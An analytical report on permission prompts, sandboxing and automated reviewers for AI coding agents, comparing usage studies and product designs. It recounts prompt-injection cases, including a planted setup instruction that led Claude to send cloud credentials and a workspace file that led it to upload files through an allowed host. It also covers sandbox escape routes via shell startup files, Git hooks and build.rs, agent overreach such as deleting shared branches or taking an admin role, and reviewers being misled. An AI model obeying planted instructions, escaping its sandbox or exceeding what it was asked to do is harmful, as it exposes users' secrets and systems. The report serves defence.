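Vance and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for showing people unrealistically many warnings in a short session. That criticism applies less to AI editors, where a developer may see dozens of prompts in a day. Two of the experiments they reviewed, both by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, resemble the situation of a developer who no longer reads the command. In the first (2013), people answered a rapid series of dialogs whose content then changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second (2014), the share of people who noticed a change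 fell to a third when a dialog was shown more often. The participants were online workers, who probably had less to lose than a developer with a production database.

### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that people did not ignore most warnings they had seen before, which is evidence that habituation is not inevitable. They recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome through telemetry, the usage data that browsers collect from users who agree to share it. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites that trick people into giving up passwords, and certificate errors, which occur when a browser can't confirm a site's identity.

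The table shows how often users clicked through to the site. The last column is the number of Chrome warnings of each type over 34 days, divided by the number of browser installations that showed at least one warning of that type.

| Warning | Clicked through, Firefox | Clicked through, Chrome | Warnings per affected Chrome installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% | 2.8 |
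| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | 1.9 |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% | 3.7 |

Users heeded five of the six kinds of warning most of the time. They also showed some thought when they proceeded past a warning. Firefox's option to remember a certificate exception permanently was ticked by default, and users unticked it 21.3% of the times they saw it. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored warnings more often, partly because participants felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

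The exception, Chrome's certificate warning, fits the critics' account. Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this repetition made Chrome users pay less attention. Counting repeat visits in Chrome could also explain part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. If someone leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times, Chrome shows ten warnings and records nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Firefox shows two warnings and records one click-through, a rate of 50%, for the same behavior.

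A comparison within Chrome avoids this problem. The most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56.0% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4%. Users had clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. But users may also consider an expired-certificate warning more carefully because they don't expect it on a site that used to work.

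How often warnings are correct may matter as much as how often they appear. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, whereas certificate errors often came from badly configured but harmless sites. People may have heeded the first two because those warnings had rarely been wrong. If so, they were responding reasonably to experience, and users may likewise learn to disregard permission prompts, because most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless.

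Certificate warnings are also much rarer than permission prompts can be. Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged 3.7 in 34 days. A developer who gets fifty permission prompts a day would see 1,250 over the 25 weekdays in that period. The browser study therefore shows that people can keep heeding a rare and accurate warning, but not that they would heed one that interrupts them fifty times a day and is nearly always about something safe.

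Technical skill doesn't seem to protect people either. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 8.9%. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident about their computers or be more willing to take risks. They did not measure skill directly, but used Linux and early test versions of the browsers as rough signs of it. In some comparisons the difference disappeared or reversed. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that developers will handle prompts more carefully because they know more.

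### The approval rates from Claude Code

People who think prompts train users to click through often cite two figures from Anthropic. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the approval rate had risen to 97%, with users refusing only the 3% already mentioned.

Users may approve most requests out of habit or, as defenders of prompts reply, because most requests are safe. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent proposed fewer bad actions. It could also reflect a change in who was answering prompts, because auto mode arrived during the same year and took some users out of the count. Anthropic's test with planted commands is more direct evidence of fatigue, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer.

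Anthropic's usage data also suggest that some attention shifts from approving actions to monitoring the agent. Experienced Claude Code users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may have decided to watch its general direction and step in when it goes wrong. That is reasonable for catching a mistaken edit, but it works poorly for a deletion that takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS. Anthropic adds that drift becomes harder to notice as commands grow more ambitious and users run several agents at once.

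### Developers who check the code but not the action

Approval rates don't show whether users read what they approved. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who were currently using coding agents. They recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and 79.2% named Claude Code among the agents they used most.

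Survey respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The table shows the share of each group that answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type.

| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Review generated code less carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
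| Aware of an incident or concerning practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Aware of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between careful and less careful code reviewers is small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions demand different things. A developer can study a finished code change and return to it later, but approving an action means predicting its effects, often in the middle of other work, and the action may leave no trace in the code.

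Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve, without checking, four of the more dangerous types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that people who inspect diffs are more careful in general.

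Respondents were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% often approved reading them without close review. The share was highest, 36%, for reaching the internet, outside services or connected tools. These shares also imply that people who skim one type of request tend to skim others, or at least tend to give similar answers down a list. If the answers were unrelated, about 81% of respondents would have reported the habit for at least one of the seven types, even if every type had the lowest share of 21% (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure was 64%.

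In 48 of the 77 comparisons that Wu and colleagues made, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. These developers did not compensate with other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, which would have left many with little to examine after a bad approval.

The most surprising result is that people who had heard of leaked secrets or similar incidents reported less careful approval. Their odds of having the habit were about three times those of people who knew of no incident. Heavy use could explain some of this, since heavy users may hear about more incidents and also get more tired of prompts. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds were still 2.76 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78.

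The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless. Careless approval may instead lead to incidents, which the developer then knows about first-hand. Workload could also drive both, and the adjustment did not cover it. Some people tend to tick many boxes or agree with survey questions regardless of content, which can make unrelated answers look connected. Wu and colleagues checked one version of this by removing the twelve people who gave identical answers for all seven types of action, and the association remained.

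Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "close review" meant. Their answers depend on memory and honesty, as Salerno and colleagues' figures do, so the true share could be higher than 64%. It could also be lower, because the survey had no question about allow rules. A developer whose rule lets test commands run without a prompt might have counted those commands as approvals without close review.

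Wu and colleagues don't treat every approval without close review as a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk action may not need it. That reasoning is weaker for actions involving secrets or destructive commands, and for the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These respondents reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

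The survey by Wu and colleagues is evidence that approval without close review is common among people who know the risks, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation. Habituation could explain it, but so could a reasoned choice to save time. The important gap for the critics' case is that the survey never counted prompts. Wu and colleagues list the idea that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session as a hypothesis for future studies. A third of respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, which is closer to a description of habituation, but they could have had good reasons to relax.

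Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved generated code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to say so. The correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and either could cause the other. One possible explanation is that frequent prompts use up effort that developers would otherwise put into checking the code.

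## The case for a sandbox and prompts only at its edge

Advocates of sandboxing agree that people stop reading repetitive prompts, but they blame the way editors run commands. When an agent's commands run with the developer's full access to the machine, approving even a routine test run carries some risk. If a sandbox limited that access, the editor would need to prompt only when a command tried to reach something beyond those limits, such as a website or a folder outside the project.

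*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) makes this argument for Cursor and adds that approval fatigue gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts.

Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approvals, which determine whether a command may start without a prompt, from sandboxes, which limit what the command can reach as it runs. These limits also apply to any program the command starts, so they cover effects that a prompt doesn't show. For example, a sandbox that allowed writes only in the test area would probably have stopped Claude Code's cleanup from deleting about 48,000 live files through Windows junctions. But Claude Code has a sandbox on Windows only when it runs inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

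### What a sandboxed command can reach

The table shows the default limits of four sandboxes, according to their makers' documentation. The Cursor row describes the macOS sandbox that Cursor announced with version 2.0.

| Product | Files a command can read | Files it can change | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Almost everything on the computer, including credential files | The working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | None until the user or an automated reviewer allows a host |
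| Cursor | Everything except files the user has told Cursor to ignore | The open project and a temporary folder | None |
| Zed | Most of the file system | Open project folders, except Git's own data, and a temporary folder | None |
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot | Configured paths, with protection for locations such as SSH keys | Configured paths, with protection for shell settings | Unrestricted |

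Claude Code and Zed restrict reading much less than writing, so they rely mainly on the network limit to keep secrets on the machine. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. The proxy checks each host name against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. By default, it doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic.

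Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and the network. If the network were open, a hijacked agent could read an SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and send it to an attacker. If the agent could write to any file, it could get around the network limit by adding a command to the shell's startup file. The next time the developer opened a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox with full internet access.

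Some files inside the project need protection for the same reason. Cursor blocks changes to Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. Otherwise an agent in the sandbox could write a hook that the developer's next commit would run outside it.

An internal exercise at Anthropic supports the case for these limits. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that only file and network limits remain effective in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and a model had no reason to flag it. The company did not report repeating the exercise with those limits in place.

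### How the operating system enforces the limits

On macOS, Cursor, Claude Code and Zed all use Seatbelt, which runs a command under a profile of permitted operations. The profile also applies to every program the command starts. Seatbelt dates from 2007, and although Apple deprecated it in 2016, Chrome still uses it. Haugland and colleagues rejected three alternatives. Containers would have limited Cursor to Linux programs, virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run.

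On Linux, Cursor combines two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock restricts which files a program can use, and seccomp blocks unsafe system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Claude Code and Zed use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a command with a restricted view of the system, where the project folder can be writable and the rest of the disk read-only. On Windows, all three products run their Linux sandbox inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL).

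### One command that stays inside and one that asks

Take the billing project again, this time in Claude Code's Manual mode with the sandbox on and set to approve sandboxed commands automatically. The agent proposes this test run:

`python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py`

Claude Code starts `pytest` without a prompt. The sandbox allows Python to load libraries from elsewhere on the disk and `pytest` to write its cache in the project folder. The tests don't need the network, so the command finishes and Claude Code returns the output to the model. If the test file had tried to change the shell's startup file, the operating system would have blocked the write.

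The output shows that a library is missing, so the agent proposes to install it:

`pip install freezegun`

This command also starts inside the sandbox without a prompt. It then tries to contact `pypi.org`, the public index of Python packages, which isn't on the list of allowed hosts. Claude Code pauses the connection and asks the user whether to allow it. "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in future sessions too. The package itself comes from a second host, `files.pythonhosted.org`, so one installation can produce two prompts. Each approval also covers anything that later commands in the session send to that host.

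Some commands can't work in the sandbox, including those for Docker, which runs programs in containers. After such a command fails, the agent can propose running it again without the sandbox, and the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". If the user approves, the command runs with the user's full access. An old allow rule can remove this prompt. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows `curl` also lets a failed `curl` command run again outside the sandbox without asking. Users can disable these retries.

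### How Zed asks, and what changed in VS Code

In Zed, the agent must request extra access before the action runs. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists requests for particular hosts, the whole internet, particular folders, almost all files, or no sandbox. The user can grant a request for a single action, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently. Zed advises users to refuse an overly broad request and ask the agent for a narrower one. The agent's stated reason helps the user compare the request with the task, but a hijacked agent could also give a plausible reason.

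In Zed, users can't give a sandboxed command write access to Git's own data, even if they allow writing almost everywhere else. An agent therefore needs permission to leave the sandbox before it can commit changes from the terminal. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration inside the project's `.git` folder, so the agent can commit from inside the sandbox. Zed's rule produces more prompts for ordinary work, but it keeps a sandboxed command from destroying the project's saved history.

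VS Code's January 2026 release introduced a sandbox as an experimental feature for macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). In May, GitHub announced that commands needing the network would automatically rerun with broader network access but the same file limits. By November the sandbox was in preview on macOS, Linux and WSL2 and experimental on Windows, but users still had to turn it on.

Even then, the network stays open unless the user changes another setting, according to *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code*. This avoids many prompts, because internet access is the most common reason Cursor's sandboxed agents ask for approval. But a command can then read a password in a project file and send it anywhere. OpenAI, by contrast, starts Codex with the network off.

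VS Code's sandbox gives at least some protection to users who would approve every prompt anyway. Microsoft says that an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands when the user selects "Allow all".

### What the 40% and 84% figures measure

Haugland and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They don't give a sample size or a period, define a stop, or say whether the two groups did similar work. When they wrote, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox, so some of the difference could come from which users and tasks were in that third.

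Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts "in our internal usage", which presumably means use by its own staff. It gives no sample size or method, and it repeated the figure in 2026 without adding them. Anthropic's developers may also set up their machines differently from ordinary users and give the agent different work.

For a developer who gets fifty prompts a day, a 40% cut would leave thirty and an 84% cut would leave eight. The reduction also depends on how often each product prompted before sandboxing, so the difference doesn't show that Claude Code has the better sandbox. Claude Code prompted for most commands at the time, so it had many prompts to remove.

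Both figures measure interruptions, not harm prevented. An editor that ran every command without asking or limiting anything would reduce prompts by 100%. Anthropic says that its sandbox "safely" reduces prompts, but it did not publish a comparison of harmful actions with and without the sandbox. The best support for the safety claim is that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so a command can't change a file it isn't permitted to change. However, a bug in the operating system or the editor can let a command escape.

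### Setup work and silent failure

The first objection is that a sandbox takes work to set up. Seatbelt is built into macOS, but Claude Code users on Linux may have to install bubblewrap and another tool, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile before bubblewrap will run. Windows users need WSL2. Advocates can reply that setup is mostly a one-time job, while prompts return every day. A company can also configure the sandbox for all its developers.

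A sandbox that fails without the user noticing is more worrying. If a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, and Zed may do so with a warning in the command's output. A user who misses the warning may trust limits that aren't there. Kilo, another coding tool that works in VS Code, handles this more safely. Its *Sandboxing* describes how it refuses to run the affected tool and tells the user why. Claude Code has a similar option to exit if the sandbox can't start.

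But refusing to run can stop work altogether. In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user reported that the agent could no longer run commands after an update. The user had checked that the machine met the sandbox's requirements, and asked whether there was a supported way to turn the sandbox off.

### Tasks that need the network or real credentials

Agents also need to install packages, push code and query databases. Most database clients and plain SSH can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host, because they don't use its proxy. Developers can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but an excluded command has the developer's full access. Excluding `docker compose` is especially risky because it follows instructions in a project file that the agent can edit.

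For credentials, Claude Code offers a narrower solution called masking. If a command needs a GitHub token, it receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token when the command sends a request to GitHub, so the command never has access to the real token. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting.

Masking a credential prevents its theft but not its misuse. A command that can authenticate to a hosting service can still delete a database there if the token permits it. In the PocketOS case, a closed network would have forced the agent to ask before contacting Railway. But if Crane had already allowed that host for routine work, the deletion could have gone through without another prompt.

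An attacker can also use an allowed host to take data out. An outside researcher showed this in Claude Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic fixed this with another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Few users could build such a check for every service they allow.

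### Damage inside the project

A sandbox doesn't protect the files it lets the agent change. The earlier Python command that deletes the `billing` folder would still run because that folder is inside the project. If `DIR` were empty, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` could also delete the project's files, though the rest of the disk would be intact. Frequent commits make the lost files easier to recover, provided the sandbox protects the Git history or the developer keeps a copy elsewhere.

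The agent can also change a project file that later does harm outside the sandbox. Zed gives the example of `build.rs`, a file in Rust projects whose code runs before the program is built. An agent could add a malicious one, which would run with the developer's full access when they built the project from an ordinary terminal. Zed recommends reviewing changes before a commit, but some editor features run project code automatically in the background, so the malicious code may already have run by then.

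The sandbox also covers only part of what an agent does. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands, while the tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and connecting to local tool servers run outside it. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a password file doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. To put everything behind the same limits, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure.

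### Will people click through the remaining prompts too?

The critics' argument about habituation could also apply to prompts at the sandbox's edge. Haugland and colleagues found that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic tests and builds. At first, Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the error messages to identify which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend that the agent request wider permissions. The agents recovered better, but encouraging them to ask will also give users more requests to approve.

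As a rough calculation, suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a sandbox removes 84% of prompts, all of them for harmless actions. One in 160 of the remaining prompts would then be harmful. A developer who used to see fifty prompts a day would see only eight, and would still meet a harmful one about every twenty working days. Eight prompts a day are much easier to read, but with 159 harmless requests for every harmful one, the developer could still learn to click "Allow" without reading.

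The browser warnings that people heeded were rare and usually correct. A sandbox makes prompts rarer, but most requests to install a package or contact a website will still be legitimate. Visual Studio Code's documentation warns users not to treat broader access as a routine way to complete a task. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user can approve a command that then runs outside Claude Code's sandbox. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic published the approval rate for the prompts that remained, which would help show whether users treat them differently.

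Users can reduce these prompts further by allowing the hosts and folders they need in advance. OpenAI recommends adjusting Codex's limits this way instead of relying on one-off exceptions. But every saved permission also widens what a hijacked agent can reach. Claude Code can instead refuse any host the user hasn't allowed, which leaves no prompt to click through but blocks some legitimate work.

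Another option is to keep the sandbox and have a model review requests to go beyond it. Codex's Auto-review sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI, this changes who decides but does not widen the sandbox's standing limits.

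## The case for an automated reviewer in place of the user

Codex's Auto-review puts the fourth position into practice by having a model decide on most risky actions, so the user rarely has to. Supporters share the critics' concern that users tire of prompts, and argue that a model doesn't get bored, so it can check the fiftieth request of the day as closely as the first. It can also compare an action with what the user asked for, which a sandbox can't do. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub lets an agent open a pull request or delete a branch there, even if the user wanted neither.

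Anthropic and OpenAI first argued that an automated reviewer is better than no review. When Anthropic explained its reviewer in March 2026, it conceded that people who carefully approve every action would arguably lose some safety by switching. It aimed the reviewer mainly at people who would otherwise turn prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, similarly argue that frequent prompts push users toward full access or very broad allow rules, which protect them less than an imperfect reviewer would.

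### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Ordinary software approves most actions before they reach the reviewer. Claude Code allows file reads, text searches and other tools that can't change anything, as well as commands that match a narrow allow rule. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control, except for a few protected files, including Git's own data and shell startup files. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

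The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, roughly one word, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Few actions need this slower check. Other makers have adopted the design. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes two similar stages that run on whichever fast model the user has configured.

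The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes tool output, because an attacker may have written the file or web page that a tool returned. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger's server and the agent tries to follow them, the reviewer receives the resulting command but not the page, and nothing in the user's messages would justify the command. A separate check scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.

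Leaving material out can hide where the agent got its information. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic instead withheld the user's messages too, the reviewer missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

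The reviewer is instructed to judge what a command will do, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can check the script, because its text was part of an earlier tool call. It usually can't check a file that existed before the session. In the billing project, it would approve or refuse `pytest` without seeing the contents of `test_invoice.py`, much like a developer who reads only the prompt.

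According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a project, because a hostile repository could use them to add its own allow rules. But a project can also contain a CLAUDE.md file, and text planted there could still reach the reviewer.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After repeated refusals reach limits that users can't change, Claude Code goes back to ordinary prompts. If the reviewer gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

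### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic adapted this example from its log of real incidents. A developer types "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, which changes nothing and so needs no review. It then picks the branches whose names match a pattern and proposes a command like this:

`git push origin --delete feature/login feature/search`

The command would change something, so it goes to the fast filter, which should flag it. The slower check then compares it with the developer's message. The developer asked for a cleanup but didn't name any branch or mention the server, and may have meant only local branches. Deleting shared branches is destructive and may be irreversible, so the reviewer should block the command.

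The agent might then delete only local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove. If the developer replies "you can delete branches", the block should stay, because the reply doesn't identify a target. A reply such as "Delete feature/login and feature/search from the server" should lift the block, but only for that deletion.

The refusal gives the developer a chance to explain which branches they meant, which partly answers the argument for asking first. However, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If the agent finds another way to do the task, the developer may learn about the ambiguity only from the notice that Claude Code blocked a command.

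### The error rates Anthropic published in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on harmless actions, cases of overreach, and data leaks. The harmless actions came from its employees' normal use of Claude Code. The cases of overreach came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company generated the data leaks artificially.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
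|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless actions | Refused | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn the filter's objections, so it reduces false refusals but adds misses. Here it allowed about 810 harmless actions that the filter had blocked, and let through another 39 data leaks. If a developer's agent sends the reviewer fifty harmless actions a day, the filter alone would refuse about four a day, while the two stages together would refuse about one a week.

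Even if the reviewer refused only 0.4% of harmless requests, most of its refusals would probably be mistakes. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, a reviewer with the March error rates would refuse 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five refusals in six would be wrong. A person who was alerted to every refusal might soon ignore the alerts. Auto mode avoids this by sending refusals to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the work, so a false refusal usually adds only one retry.

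The 17% figure is the most important and the least certain. It corresponds to nine of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a model to catch. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on the same set, so its 6.6% may look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. It took one user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push, which can overwrite the history on the server. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic had already instructed the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. It tried rewording the instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm. The reviewer therefore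 tends to fail at judging what the user meant, as defenders of prompts would expect.

### How Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, judges requests such as blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user who approved requests by hand would have seen 720 prompts instead of three.

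The table compares the two designs. The description of how Codex's reviewer works comes from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, and the reviewer's error rates come from Trębacz and colleagues.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Most shell commands, web requests and outside services, and edits outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
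| What it receives | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output |
| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| False-refusal rate | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

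The error rates don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI measured false refusals only on requests to leave the sandbox, after the sandbox had already handled the easy cases. Auto-review refused 0.07% of all actions. Users approve nearly everything, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of those requests. OpenAI's normal traffic contained too few dangerous actions, so OpenAI also used invented cases of overreach, which can be easier or harder than real ones.

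The designs also leave different gaps. A command that deletes the `billing` folder can run inside Codex's sandbox without review, whereas auto mode would normally send it to the reviewer. But auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits to project files. Codex's reviewer can use tool output to check where a job number came from, and it can occasionally look things up itself, but hostile text in that output can also reach it. The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included other kinds of harm, such as deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of those misses to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse.

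They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They don't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### The new default and the tests behind it

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for one paid plan, when Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. On 7 August the company announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code from 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had chosen another default kept it, though some would see a one-time question about switching. An update on 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week.

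By August Anthropic was making a stronger claim than in March, reporting that auto mode had matched or beaten manual approval on every measure it tried, including a comparison with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of flagged sessions. It still made an exception for high-stakes production changes, and its documentation warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that contributed tests. It worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the reviewer again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously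 missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Across both sets of attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. If the reviewer had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks at first, the reported changes would leave it missing nearly 8% of them. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic didn't report whether the stronger reviewer also refused more harmless actions.

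Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Product and model | With the reviewer | With no reviewer or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex: GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The lack of successful attacks on Claude Code is weak evidence for auto mode's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted all but about one attack in 1,100 without it, leaving the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The test provides more evidence about Codex's reviewer, which was associated with a fall of more than two thirds in successful attacks. The test also doesn't rule out a small failure rate for Claude Code. By the rule of thumb used earlier, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4%,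 but ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tools instead of each company's. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newer version could change them.

Anthropic also reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal, which it took as a sign that auto mode was useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶). Anthropic's own examples are more persuasive because they describe what the reviewer stopped. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with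 full administrative control.

### Independent tests and criticism

The results look much worse when the user's request leaves room for doubt. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests about running and deploying software. Each request had a clear goal but was vague about which targets it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The researchers used an answer key to check 253 actions that changed something.

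Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip the reviewer. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, in tasks that involved clearing out old files and records. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, the agents often got the same result by editing a state file, which records what the system contains. Anthropic assumes that developers can undo project edits. This is true for source code, but an edit to a state file may affect systems outside the project.

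The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. It refused the other 29.7%, but it also refused 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it was no more likely to refuse an unauthorised action than an authorised one. A stricter or looser setting wouldn't fix that. Ji and colleagues caution that their deliberately ambiguous tasks differ from normal use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also ran the test in the spring, before the changes Anthropic made after Apollo's pilot. Still, people do write vague requests, and Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own misses.

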